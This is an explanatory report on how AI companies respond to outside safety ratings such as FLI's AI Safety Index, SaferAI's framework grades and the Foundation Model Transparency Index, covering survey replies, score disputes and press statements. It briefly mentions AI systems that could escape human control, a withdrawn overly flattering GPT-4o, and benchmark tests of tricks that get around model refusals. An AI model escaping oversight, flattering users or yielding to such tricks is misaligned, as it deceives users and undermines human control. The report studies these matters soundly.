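# How AI Developers Respond to External Safety Ratings, and Whether the Ratings Change What They Do

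## What the ratings are and how they could influence a company

An external safety rating is a score or grade that an outside body publishes on an AI developer's safety or transparency practices. Developers here are companies that train large general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Much of what they do to test a model or contain its risks happens out of public view, and until recently few laws required them to describe it. Since 2023, several nonprofits and university researchers have scored these companies side by side. These raters cannot fine a company or block a model's release, so their ratings can influence a company only through the people who read them.

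### The raters

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has published the AI Safety Index four times, in December 2024, July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. *AI Safety Index* (2024) assessed six companies on 42 indicators, such as whether a company's whistleblowing policy is public. *AI Safety Index* (2026) assessed nine companies on 37 indicators. FLI staff gather the evidence, and a panel of outside experts (seven in both of those editions) gives each company letter grades in six domains, from risk assessment to "existential safety", meaning preparation for AI systems that could escape human control. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator, without a set formula. FLI then averages the experts' grades within each domain and averages the domains, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

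In July 2026 Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, and Mistral came last with 0.33, an F. The letter grades call for some caution because FLI reports OpenAI's inconsistently. OpenAI scored 2.28, just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+, and FLI gives it a C in the table but a C+ in the accompanying text.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, grades only a developer's safety framework, which is its published policy for identifying and managing severe risks from its models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0% if the framework didn't mention it to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Anthropic's framework scored highest overall at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The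 criteria are deliberately aspirational, and a company that copied the best of the twelve frameworks on each criterion would still score only 51%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) measures only what a company tells the public about its foundation models, which are large general-purpose models on which others build products. It has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point, on matters such as the energy used in the final training run, the main sources of licensed data and the rules for acceptable use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the third edition, following those of October 2023 and May 2024.

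AI Lab Watch is a website where the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman scored companies on a broad range of safety practices. It has not been updated since September 2025. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, wrote "I don't feel great about the numbers" and called the site mostly a collection of information. When a reader pressed the point, Stein-Perlman defended the numbers as much better than nothing.

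The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks changes that companies make to their published commitments. Such a record shows the date a promise changed, which a yearly grade does not.

The raters share some of their evidence. FLI takes its safety-framework indicators and much of the underlying evidence from SaferAI, and it draws on AI Lab Watch for its record of technical safety research. Two bad grades for one company may therefore rest partly on the same material. But the raters can also disagree sharply. SaferAI's rating, by Stelling and colleagues, gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI assessed only the companies' safety frameworks, and Meta's contained more explicit commitments, whereas AI Lab Watch also counted things like published safety research.

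### From the first request to the press

The 2025 FMTI is the easiest rating to follow from start to finish, because Wan and colleagues published their timetable. The team designed new indicators between January and March 2025 and sent them to outside reviewers in March and April. Companies had already influenced the indicators by then. Partly because of conversations with them in earlier rounds, the team asked for the top five data sources instead of all of them. It also agreed to award the point when a developer doesn't have a figure, such as its energy use, but names the supplier that does.

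In late April the team asked 23 companies to submit reports on themselves. Seven agreed, and the other 16 declined or did not reply. The team still scored six of those 16, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, using reports it compiled from public documents, with an AI agent searching in parallel. The remaining ten received no score.

The participants had four weeks to address all 100 indicators, and could ask for up to two more weeks. A company makes its most consequential choice at this stage, when it decides for each indicator whether to publish information it has so far kept private. Two team members then independently scored every answer. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 company-indicator pairs and settled the other 138 by discussion.

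The next step was the score review, the period before publication when a company sees its draft scores and may correct or contest them. All 13 companies received drafts, including the six that had submitted nothing, and had one week for a first reply. Many then had long email exchanges and video meetings. During the review, a company can point to a document that the scorers missed, argue that its answer meets the criterion, or disclose more. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.71 points. The final average was 40.69, so nearly a quarter of it was gained during the review. Wan and colleagues do not separate the points that came from new disclosure from those that came from fixing the scorers' oversights, so the increase does not measure how much the public learned.

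The companies then received the finished reports for a last check, and the release materials a few days before publication in December. By that point they could do little except prepare a statement.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives companies less opportunity to influence their scores. On 20 April 2026, it emailed companies a survey asking for information that is not public. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, gave its panel the material the same day and published in July. FLI lists no score review among these steps, so the survey is a company's main chance to add evidence. Completing the survey is also one of the ten indicators in the information-sharing domain, so a reply counts in a company's favour whatever it reveals. Companies can influence SaferAI's ratings by revising their frameworks. When companies did so during the assessment, SaferAI scored the affected criteria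 again.

Once the grades are published, journalists may report them and ask a company for comment, and the company can welcome its grade, dispute it or say nothing. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (July 2026) covered FLI's fourth edition and named the four companies that had not answered the survey that spring, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. It also noted that FLI has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panellists share its concerns, which a company could cite to dispute a bad grade.

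### Why a grade might matter to a company

Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and FLI's president, told IEEE Spectrum in December 2024 that FLI intended the index to give companies incentives to improve, not to shame anyone. He hoped executives would treat it as universities treat the U.S. News & World Report rankings: they may dislike the grade, but once it attracts attention they want a better one next year. SaferAI has the same hope, according to a TIME article that Longterm Wiki reproduces.

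University rankings are a mixed precedent. Depo (2024, *Daedalus*) observes that large institutions with more resources often rank higher, and that a ranking can make a programme look better than it is. Ratings of AI companies could easily have similar problems. A company with spare policy staff will find a 100-item report less of a burden, and Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports and engaged more with the team scored considerably higher.

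Tegmark intends the ratings to influence companies through their reputations. Stelling and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Five large developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all ranked in the middle of the 2025 FMTI, and Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to seek a high one. If so, ratings would lead the lowest-ranked companies to improve but have little effect on the rest. This is a conjecture based on one year's results, and five similar companies might score alike for other reasons.

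Rivalry between companies could add to the pressure. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who sat on FLI's first panel, said in Hardin's (2024) press release, *AI Safety Index Released*, that such evaluations can "encourage competitors to adopt more responsible approaches". One reason is that once one developer has committed to outside auditors, its rivals can no longer call the idea impractical. But rivalry can also lower standards. Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, so one company's lapse can loosen another's rules. A year after the first index, Tegmark himself told the Los Angeles Times, in an article carried on Magzter, that unregulated AI companies "just don't have the incentives to prioritize safety", so he evidently did not think the grades had supplied them.

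Ratings could also influence a company less visibly, through its employees. Staff who already want a stronger policy can show a published grade to their managers, and recruits can use it to compare employers. Direct evidence for this is thin. The closest is that Wan and colleagues observed companies developing internal transparency processes for the 2024 FMTI. This shows that a rating can affect how a company works internally, even if the processes served only to complete the forms.

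Customers have a more obvious stake, because a business that builds on a model may inherit its risks. The top three companies on the 2025 FMTI (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to other businesses. This could be because buyers reward disclosure, or because such companies were used to documenting their products before anyone graded them.

Finally, ratings can influence companies through law. Legislators can turn a rater's indicators into legal duties, and regulators can use a rater's close reading to identify company promises that are too vague to enforce. This matters more now that some laws rely on companies' own documents. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

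### What would count as an effect

A rating can be followed by disclosure, a change in written policy, or a change in practice, and these are easy to confuse. In the 2026 survey, OpenAI told FLI that outside safety tests of its model had finished only after broad use of the model inside the company. That answer is disclosure, because it gave outsiders more information but did not change when the tests ran. If OpenAI now wrote into its safety framework that outside tests must come before internal use, its written policy would change. Its practice would change only when its staff waited for the results before using the model.

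A company can stop at any of these points. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. They also warn that public assessment may tempt companies to make strong commitments mainly for show. A company may also do more internally than it has written down.

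The ratings differ in how much of this they can detect. The FMTI measures disclosure, SaferAI's percentages measure written policy, and the Future of Life Institute's grades combine disclosure, policy and practice. Those grades include some direct evidence of how models behave, such as results on safety benchmarks, but the institute acknowledges that for most internal practice it cannot verify company claims and must assume that official reports are truthful. A score can therefore rise because a company answered the rater, or because the scoring changed, while the company's safety practice stayed the same. We call such a rise a measurement gain.

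Even when a company really changes its practices after a rating, the rating may not be the cause. Suppose a town puts up a sign in March that shows drivers their speed, and traffic is slower by June. The sign's effect is the difference between the June speed and what the June speed would have been without the sign. That second speed is the counterfactual, and nobody can measure it directly. If road works began on the same street in April, they are a confounder, another cause that could explain the slowdown. For AI companies, the confounder is often a new law. FLI reported in July 2026 that five developers had published and updated fuller safety frameworks as compliance deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. FLI and SaferAI grade these same frameworks.

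## Which companies answer the raters' questions

A company first responds to a rating when it decides whether to answer the rater's questions, before the grades come out. FLI names the companies that answered its survey and publishes their replies in full, and the FMTI team reports how many companies agreed to take part. More companies answer FLI now than in 2024, while the number reporting to the FMTI has halved.

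### Four rounds of FLI's survey

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) sent 85 questions to six companies for the first edition of its AI Safety Index. Only xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, since renamed Z.ai, filled in the form. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta emailed links to material they had already published, and OpenAI declined to provide any information. The appendix to *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) reproduces these four companies' replies.

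OpenAI answered the next survey, in mid-2025, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind began answering later that year. Meta answered for the first time in 2026, but xAI, which had answered every earlier survey, did not answer that year.

| Company | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Declined | Yes | Yes | Yes |
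| Anthropic | Links only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Links only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Links only | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Not rated | No | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not rated | Not rated | No | No |
| Mistral | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | No |
| **Response rate** | 2 of 6 (33%) | 3 of 7 (43%) | 5 of 8 (63%) | 5 of 9 (56%) |

The rate is lower in the last column because FLI added Mistral, which did not answer. Meta answered for the first time and xAI stopped answering, so those two changes offset each other. Among the six companies that FLI has rated every time, the number answering rose from two to three to five, then stayed at five. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, which FLI added later, have never answered.

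After the first round, the Future of Life Institute also made its survey easier to complete, cutting it to 34 questions, most of them multiple choice, and giving companies about three weeks to respond. OpenAI refused the original long survey but has answered every shorter one, so part of the increase in responses may come from the lighter workload.

### What the companies disclosed

xAI gave the frankest answers, in 2024. It reported that no cybersecurity experts were working on its frontier AI, compared with 50 at Zhipu AI. When the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked about an internal audit team, xAI's respondent wrote, "I, Dan, look around and go to various random meetings". The company had no safety team yet but was starting interviews, and the respondent promised to write up whistleblower protections soon. Few companies would put any of this in a policy document. FLI reports that its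 panel gave xAI an F in four of the six domains but a C for transparency and communication, the joint highest grade in that domain.

Since July 2025 the survey has had four parts. Nearly half the questions are about whistleblowing. The rest cover testing by outside organisations before a model's release, the use of new models inside the company, and safety teams and procedures. Companies may skip any question they find difficult or inconvenient, and many do.

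The Future of Life Institute asks companies to name their technical safety teams and give the number of staff in each. In the answers published in July 2025, xAI reported three people on safety engineering, which included longer-term research, and one on product safety. It gave no figure in the next survey. Zhipu AI called its number confidential in July 2025, then reported 20 to 30 people in December and "10+" in July 2026. It named different teams each time, so the drop may only reflect whom it counted. OpenAI and Anthropic have described their teams without giving a headcount, as Meta did in its one reply. Google DeepMind left the question blank in both of its replies.

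The answers on outside testing are more useful. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute began asking companies about their ties to their testers. OpenAI listed three organisations with which it had no financial ties: METR, a nonprofit evaluator, and the American and British government institutes that test AI models. It did not list Apollo Research, SecureBio or Irregular, although all three had tested its GPT-5.5 model. Google DeepMind said that it pays its testers, but never on condition that they reach a particular conclusion. Meta named eight outside organisations but left the question about ties blank, so its answers do not show how independent those testers were. Anthropic also left that question blank.

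A company's answers can also reveal what its public documents leave out. Google DeepMind told FLI in 2026 that it had made "very minor fine-tuning changes" to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing it, and that the summary in the model card had not mentioned them. FLI's table also prints this answer about Gemini in OpenAI's column, evidently by mistake, so OpenAI's own answer is missing.

Disclosing a practice doesn't necessarily lead a company to change it. In 2026, OpenAI answered that outside tests had finished only after broad internal use. It had told the Future of Life Institute (FLI) the same thing a year earlier about a previous model, o3. FLI published that earlier answer in July 2025, so the order of the tests was open to public criticism for a year, but OpenAI didn't change it.

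Z.ai, the only company to answer all four surveys, appears to have gone backwards on outside testing. In 2024 it named a Chinese company, Hangzhou NetEase Literature Technology, as its tester. In July 2025 it said it intended to share its model with independent organisations but would not identify them. That December it named CAICT, a Chinese state research institute. In July 2026 it told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no independent testing before release. The definition of "independent" had become stricter only in the follow-up question, so that change is unlikely to explain the last answer, although a different employee may have read the question differently.

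Many other answers repeat what a company has already said. One question lists five emergency measures, such as running a live drill within the past year, for companies to tick if they have them in place. OpenAI chose "Other" in all three surveys and each time gave nearly the same account of how it withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025. Readers can tell from this account that OpenAI can roll back a model quickly, but not whether it has held a drill. Anthropic answered with links to its safety framework and transparency pages. Z.ai ticked all five measures in 2026 and offered no evidence for any of them.

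A company can get a "yes" in the table without completing the whistleblowing section. In 2026 Google DeepMind and Z.ai both selected "No changes since last year", which let them skip the rest of that section. Google DeepMind had answered those questions in December 2025, but Z.ai had refused to answer the section in both 2025 surveys, so it had no earlier answers to carry over. FLI counts both companies as full respondents in its response rate, even though they skipped nearly half of the survey.

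xAI's whistleblowing answers are harder to interpret because they changed so much within five months. In July 2025 it said that investigators needed management's approval to look into a report, that employees could not report anonymously, and that the policy covered several kinds of safety concern. According to the answers that the Future of Life Institute published that December, investigators could act independently and employees could report anonymously, but the policy covered only violations of the law. xAI may have rewritten its policy, or someone else may have filled in the form. Since the policy was private, outsiders could not check either set of answers.

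### Why companies decline

Companies have given almost no public reasons for refusing to take part. The emails from 2024 come closest. An Anthropic employee wrote that FLI's team would find "answers to many of these questions" in the linked documents, and Google DeepMind and Meta replied in much the same way. The implied reason is that the information was already public. That reason is only partly convincing, because FLI wrote the survey to collect unpublished information, and all three companies later answered a version of it. FLI reports no reason for OpenAI's refusal in 2024 or for xAI's failure to answer in 2026.

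Zhipu AI has answered the survey but withheld particular facts. In 2024 it replied "Not convenient to disclose" to eight questions, including questions about its board's powers and about the level of danger at which it would restrict access to a model. In July 2025 it said that it had an internal plan for keeping human-level AI under control, but preferred not to publish it because its models had not reached that level. A year later it gave the Future of Life Institute a different reason, saying that the field was developing rapidly and that many uncertainties remained.

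The terms of the survey probably deter some companies too. FLI warns them not to share confidential information because it will publish every answer. A company's lawyers may worry that a regulator or a plaintiff will quote those answers, and its executives may not want to give material to an organisation that campaigns for much stricter control of AI. No company has publicly given either reason, so these are guesses.

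### Fewer companies report to the FMTI

In 2024 the FMTI team contacted 19 companies, and 14 filed reports (74%). In 2025 it contacted 23, and seven filed (30%). The longer list explains little of the fall, because even if none of the four additional companies filed, leaving them out would raise the 2025 rate only to 37% (seven of 19).

The two raters' percentages are not directly comparable, because FLI divides the number of replies by the number of companies it grades, while the FMTI figures above use every company the team contacted. Of the 13 companies the FMTI team scored in 2025, seven (54%) filed reports, which is close to FLI's rates of 63% and 56% in its two latest editions. The trends are more informative, since participation in the FMTI fell steeply while FLI gained respondents.

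Part of the explanation may be how each rater treats companies that refuse. FLI grades every company it has selected, so a company that ignores the survey still gets a grade and loses a chance to improve it. The FMTI team gave most non-participants no score in 2025, so a company that expected to do badly had a fair chance of avoiding a score by refusing. Participating in the FMTI also takes more work, and its new indicators meant companies could not simply update their 2024 reports.

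A company may also treat the two raters differently. xAI answered both of FLI's surveys in 2025 but filed no report with the FMTI that year. Anthropic filed nothing with the FMTI in the spring and did not answer FLI in June, but it answered FLI in October. These examples make it hard to call a company generally willing or unwilling to face outside scrutiny. Companies seem to decide case by case, perhaps according to who is asking, how much work the answers require and which employees have time.

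### Why a reply is weak evidence of influence

More companies are answering FLI's survey. A company that ignored FLI in 2024 and answers it in 2026 has changed its behaviour, presumably because it decided that the index is worth some attention. But answering questions about safety is a much smaller change than improving safety, and FLI's scoring makes the replies themselves harder to interpret.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has rewarded companies for replying since the first edition of its ratings, when it deducted one grade step in the transparency domain from companies that did not engage with its survey. FLI does not specify whether emailing links was enough to avoid the penalty. Meta's overall score was 0.65, an F, just below the 0.7 needed for a D-. One grade step is worth at least 0.3 in a single domain, or about 0.05 in the average of six. If FLI applied the penalty to Meta,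 an unanswered survey may have made the difference between a D- and an F.

Later editions replaced the penalty with the survey-engagement indicator. In its July 2025 grading sheet, the Future of Life Institute entered only "Survey response submitted" or "None" for each company, with a link to the response. The panel could read the answers and use them elsewhere, but a company that skipped half the questions had the same entry on this indicator as one that answered them all.

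In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed completing its survey among the "progress highlights" of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and advised Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud to complete it too. Meta then did, and its grade for information sharing rose from D- to D+. xAI stopped answering, and its grade for information sharing fell from C to D. Some of these changes may reflect how much information the raters had rather than changes in the companies' safety practices.

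The survey cannot explain much of a company's overall grade, though. If a panellist gave equal weight to all ten indicators in the information-sharing domain, survey engagement would account for a sixtieth of the overall grade. Answering the survey does not reliably raise the information-sharing grade either. Google DeepMind's fell from B to C in the first edition for which it answered the survey, perhaps because FLI had moved companies' lobbying on safety laws into that domain. In 2026 Z.ai answered and received a D for information sharing, the same grade as Alibaba Cloud and xAI, which did not answer.

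Companies also decide for themselves whether to answer, which creates a selection problem. A company with a good whistleblowing policy has more reason to answer questions about it than a company without one, so respondents could look safer than other companies even if the survey had changed nothing. The same problem affects the higher FMTI scores of companies that prepared their own reports, since a company that is already open will be more willing to prepare one. Those scores may come from prior openness, better evidence or new disclosure, and simply comparing participants with other companies cannot show how much each contributed.

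Even a sincere answer is a company's unverified account of itself. Companies have reason to avoid outright falsehoods, since employees and journalists can read their answers, but multiple-choice questions make it easy for them to interpret their own practices generously.

The best hint of influence in the survey answers is xAI's promise in 2024 to write up whistleblower protections, which FLI had just asked about. By July 2025, xAI reported that it had a policy. The question may well have prompted this, but xAI was also a young company hiring its first safety staff, and it would probably have needed such a policy anyway. Without knowing what happened inside the company between the two surveys, we can't tell how much the question contributed.

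### Industry partners in a rating of models

A rater can avoid relying on developers' participation by testing models directly. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, did this when it launched its own safety index on 1 December 2026. *Toward a safer future* (2026), the firm's announcement, includes a section on "industry partners", but this does not mean that leading developers had agreed to let the firm assess their safety practices.

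NVIDIA and Microsoft worked with Artificial Analysis on a classification of the risks that AI models pose to businesses, and 24 other organisations supported the work. The classification covers cybersecurity, data protection, harmful content, bias, and how models interact with people. The partners also identified the harms that concerned them most, and Artificial Analysis built the first version of the index around harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. None of the nine companies that FLI graded in July 2026 is listed as a partner.

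To calculate the scores, Artificial Analysis sends each model harmful requests and harmless ones of the same type. It then combines the share of harmful requests that the model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers. Refusals get more weight, but a model that refused everything would not come first. One of the five tests in the index also checks whether common tricks can get around a model's refusals. The firm runs proprietary models through their developers' services and open models on its own systems, so it does not need developers to answer a survey.

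Artificial Analysis's partners could still have influenced the scores indirectly by helping to decide which harms count. Some partners, including NVIDIA, Microsoft and AI21 Labs, develop models. Other partners do business with the large developers. In their 2026 survey answers to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI named Gray Swan as an outside tester, and Meta named Scale and Handshake. These ties are a reason to look closely at which harms Artificial Analysis left out, such as bias and manipulation, although it says it postponed them because the right response is often a matter of judgment.

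The index provides evidence about how models behave, which FLI's survey cannot. It does not measure how a company makes decisions, so a developer could rank first without a safety framework, a whistleblowing policy or any outside testers.

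## How companies dispute or dismiss their grades

A company that dislikes its score can dispute it with the rater before publication, if the rater shows it a draft, or respond to journalists afterwards. Companies that contest individual points in private often succeed, but they rarely say anything specific about the grade in public.

### Arguing over a draft score

The FMTI team gives companies the most opportunity to dispute their scores. Wan and colleagues report that in the 2025 score review, companies on average responded on 18.9 indicators and gained 9.71 points. They gained about one point for every two indicators, so either the team rejected many of their arguments or companies used some of their responses to improve answers that had already earned the point.

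AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained the most during the review, with its score rising from 47 to 66. Most companies finished between 26 and 46, so its draft score would have put it barely above them.

The simplest explanation for a rise in a company's score is that the scorers missed something the company had already published. For the six companies that filed no report, Wan and colleagues had an AI agent repeat the search for public information, and it found material that the human researchers had overlooked on an average of 13 indicators per company. These finds show how much a careful search can miss, though they don't measure errors in the draft scores, because the team added them before scoring. When a company points to an overlooked document, its score becomes more accurate although the company has changed nothing.

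A company can also earn a point by adding new information to its report during the review, such as the amount of computing power it used in training. The rating has then changed what the company tells the public, though not how it trains its models.

Persistence may help too. The team's own scorers had disagreed on nearly 11 indicators per company, so many were evidently close calls, and a company with the staff for a long exchange has a better chance of winning those. It may also learn of rules it can use. For example, a company can generally earn the point while keeping information secret if a contract forbids disclosure and the company is clear about that obligation.

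Wan and colleagues attribute only a few of the changes to the team, which adjusted some scores to apply each criterion consistently across companies. They don't break down the rest, even for AI21. Comparing the draft and final reports indicator by indicator would separate new disclosures from corrections. Until someone does that, a large gain in the review mostly shows that a company cared enough about its score to work on it. AI21 had also stopped disclosing its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions, all of which it had published a year earlier, so its gain during the review doesn't mean it had become more open overall.

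For the first FMTI, in 2023, the team scored ten companies using only public information, sent them the scores to rebut, and then published. A company could point to a page the team had missed or argue that the team had misread one. From 2024, companies could include previously unpublished information in their reports, so a dispute over a score was more likely to lead to a disclosure.

Some companies objected before any scores existed. Wan and colleagues list Adobe, Apple, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia among those that declined to take part in 2025, and summarise some of the reasons without saying who gave them. One company said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third argued that this kind of transparency is not appropriate for companies that sell to other businesses. The results are good evidence against that argument, because the three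 highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses.

### Fewer chances to contest FLI's and SaferAI's grades

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists an email address for "feedback and corrections" on the web page where it publishes its grades. A company can use it to get a mistake fixed, but journalists may already have reported the grade. FLI would benefit from showing companies a draft before publication. OpenAI, for instance, would probably have noticed that the 2026 report printed an answer about Google's Gemini model in OpenAI's column.

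Even if companies saw a draft, they would find the Future of Life Institute's grades harder to contest than the FMTI's. The FMTI team writes a justification for each of its 100 yes-or-no scores, so a company can dispute a single one. FLI's panel uses no fixed weights, and FLI keeps each panellist's grades confidential, so a company with a C in governance can't tell which indicator kept it from getting a B. It can only dispute the evidence or the whole approach.

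SaferAI has in effect told companies to contest a bad score by publishing more. Its first ratings, in October 2024, gave xAI 0 out of 5. *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* (Chow, 2024) reports that SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, attributed the score to xAI having published almost nothing about managing risk. Campos hoped xAI would do so within six months and said SaferAI could then update the grade. That offer is sensible for a rating of written policy, but it doesn't help a company that believes SaferAI misjudged what it has already written.

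### What companies tell journalists

Companies at first said almost nothing in public. Chow quoted no company on SaferAI's first ratings. When FLI published its first index that December, TIME reported that five of the six companies had not responded to its request for comment and that it could not reach the sixth, Zhipu AI. The five included Anthropic, which ranked first, and Meta, which ranked last. Later ratings drew more replies.

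| Rating | Company | Reply | What it contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI and FLI, July 2025 | Google DeepMind | The reports leave out some of its safety work | The criteria |
| FLI, Dec 2025 | Google DeepMind | It has a safety framework and keeps innovating on safety | Nothing |
| FLI, Dec 2025 | OpenAI | It tests its models rigorously and shares its research | Nothing |
| FLI, Dec 2025 | xAI | "Legacy media lies" | The press |
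| FLI, July 2026 | Mistral | The approach penalises open-source developers | The criteria |

None of these replies identifies a factual mistake in a rating, but the ratings may still have contained mistakes. A spokesperson who wants a bad grade out of the news has little reason to discuss its details, and a company can send a correction privately.

Google DeepMind had a particular reason to reply in July 2025, when SaferAI and FLI published their ratings on the same day and it had fallen behind OpenAI in both. FLI titled its press release *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025). Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that Meta had also overtaken Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings, after scoring half as much the first time.

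A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that both reports had left out some of the company's safety work and some benchmarks the industry uses. This is plainly true of SaferAI's report, which grades only written frameworks. In the same article, SaferAI's Campos accepted that Google does some good safety research but said it had scored poorly because its policies contain few solid commitments. Google DeepMind and SaferAI disagree about whether safety work deserves credit when the company hasn't committed to it. SaferAI gives none, on the reasonable view that a company can drop such work whenever it likes.

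The objection is weaker against FLI, whose panel does consider safety research and benchmark results. FLI had also sent Google DeepMind a survey through which the company could supply any missing information. Google DeepMind didn't answer that survey, though it answered the next one. Its statement to TIME also did not address Campos's most specific complaint, that the company had released Gemini 2.5 without sharing safety information.

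By December 2025, Google DeepMind had stopped contesting the criteria. The Independent's *‘Most harmful’ AI revealed in new safety study* quoted a Google spokesperson as saying that the company's safety framework "outlines specific protocols" for severe risks. This did not answer the raters, who already knew about the framework and had criticised what was in it.

OpenAI's statement also missed FLI's harshest criticism, that no company had a credible plan for controlling AI more capable than people. No company scored above a D on that. In the longest version of the statement, carried by The American Bazaar, a spokesperson said that OpenAI shares its safety frameworks, evaluations and research, and invests heavily in safety research. But OpenAI had done fairly well on openness. Axios' *AI firms flunk existential risk planning, new report finds* (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had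 earned A's and B's for information sharing, risk assessment and governance. On the harshest criticism, OpenAI's spokesperson said only that the company was strengthening its protections "to prepare for future capabilities".

xAI's reply is the easiest to over-interpret. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* described "Legacy media lies" as what seemed to be an automated response. If so, probably nobody at xAI had considered the grade before the message went out, and the insult was aimed at journalists in general. xAI had in fact answered FLI's survey for the same edition. It is possible for one employee to take a rating seriously while the press office ignores it, which is a good reason not to treat a press statement as the company's considered view.

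Silence is also hard to interpret. The Philadelphia Inquirer named OpenAI among six companies that "did not immediately respond", yet OpenAI sent statements to other outlets. The phrase may mean only that a company didn't reply before the journalist's deadline. A company that says nothing in public may also be discussing its grade internally. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, told Axios in July 2026 that the institute's survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions". Tegmark has an interest in this being true, and the only support in the article is that more than half of the companies had answered the survey.

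More surprisingly, none of these companies attacked the raters themselves. FLI would be easy to attack because it organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the largest AI models and now grades the companies that kept training them. One of its panellists, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The FMTI has a possible conflict of interest, since one of its lead authors, Kevin Klyman, took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues disclose this and say that the team had already finalised all the scores and that a colleague reviewed Klyman's work. A rival could still have used the move to criticise the index. Perhaps companies think an attack would draw more attention to their grades, and the highest-ranked ones would be discrediting a list that they lead.

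### Mistral's objection

Mistral, the French developer that came last in July 2026, made the most substantial public objection to a grade, telling Axios that FLI's approach penalises open-source efforts like its own. Mistral releases open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run on their own computers and modify. It argued that its customers decide how to deploy these models and can build in whatever safety controls they need. It added that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk, and that open models help limit this risk because outsiders can examine them.

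The argument is partly right, because a developer that gives away its weights loses control over how people use them. Going by the Future of Life Institute's definitions, two of its 37 indicators are clearly harder for such a developer to meet. One is whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through fine-tuning (training it further on new data). Anyone who has downloaded the weights can do this without the developer's permission. The other is whether the model's outputs carry a detectable watermark, which people who run the model themselves can often turn off.

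Three more indicators depend partly on a company's control over deployment. They cover how the company responds to serious incidents, whether it reports them to governments, and which safeguards and monitoring it promises in its safety framework. An open-weight developer can't see most of what people do with its model, and it can't withdraw a copy that someone has already downloaded.

The four benchmark indicators are harder to judge. If Mistral ships a model with few restrictions so that customers can add their own, the model will do worse on tests of whether it refuses harmful requests. But Mistral could instead release a cautious model and let customers loosen it, so the low score would come from its choice of default behaviour rather than its decision to publish the weights.

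That leaves 28 indicators that an open-weight developer can meet about as well as any other, although some could be classified differently. Mistral could publish a safety framework and a whistleblowing policy, explain who in the company can stop a release, and answer FLI's survey, which it left unanswered. It could also test its models for dangerous capabilities and let outsiders test them before release. Those tests arguably matter more for an open-weight developer than for a closed one, because it can't withdraw a model if someone discovers a danger later.

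The objection explains little of Mistral's low score. FLI's panel gave Mistral an F in five of the six domains and a D- in information sharing, for an overall score of 0.33. Both of the clearly harder indicators and all four benchmarks are in the "current harms" domain. If FLI had left that domain out, Mistral's average would have been at most about 0.40, which is still an F. Even an A+ in that domain would have raised its overall score to at most 1.05, a D.

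Other developers' grades don't fit the objection very well either. FLI gave Alibaba, which has released many open-weight models, a C- for current harms and praised its performance on the benchmarks. xAI did not release the weights of Grok 3, its flagship model in the 2025 FMTI, yet a year later FLI gave the company an F overall, below Alibaba. Krishan (2026) noted in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that open and closed models alike did badly on existential safety. These are loose comparisons, because companies often release some models openly and keep others closed.

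Mistral also did badly in the 2025 FMTI, a rating where openness usually helps. Wan and colleagues found that developers of open models scored higher on average than others, and IBM scored 95 out of 100 with an open-weight model. Mistral was in the bottom group and earned none of the 34 points for disclosing the data, computing power and other resources behind its model. The team assessed Mistral Medium 3, which was not open-weight, since customers could use it only through an online service. The team may have missed a few things because Mistral hadn't submitted a report, but the team did send Mistral the draft to correct.

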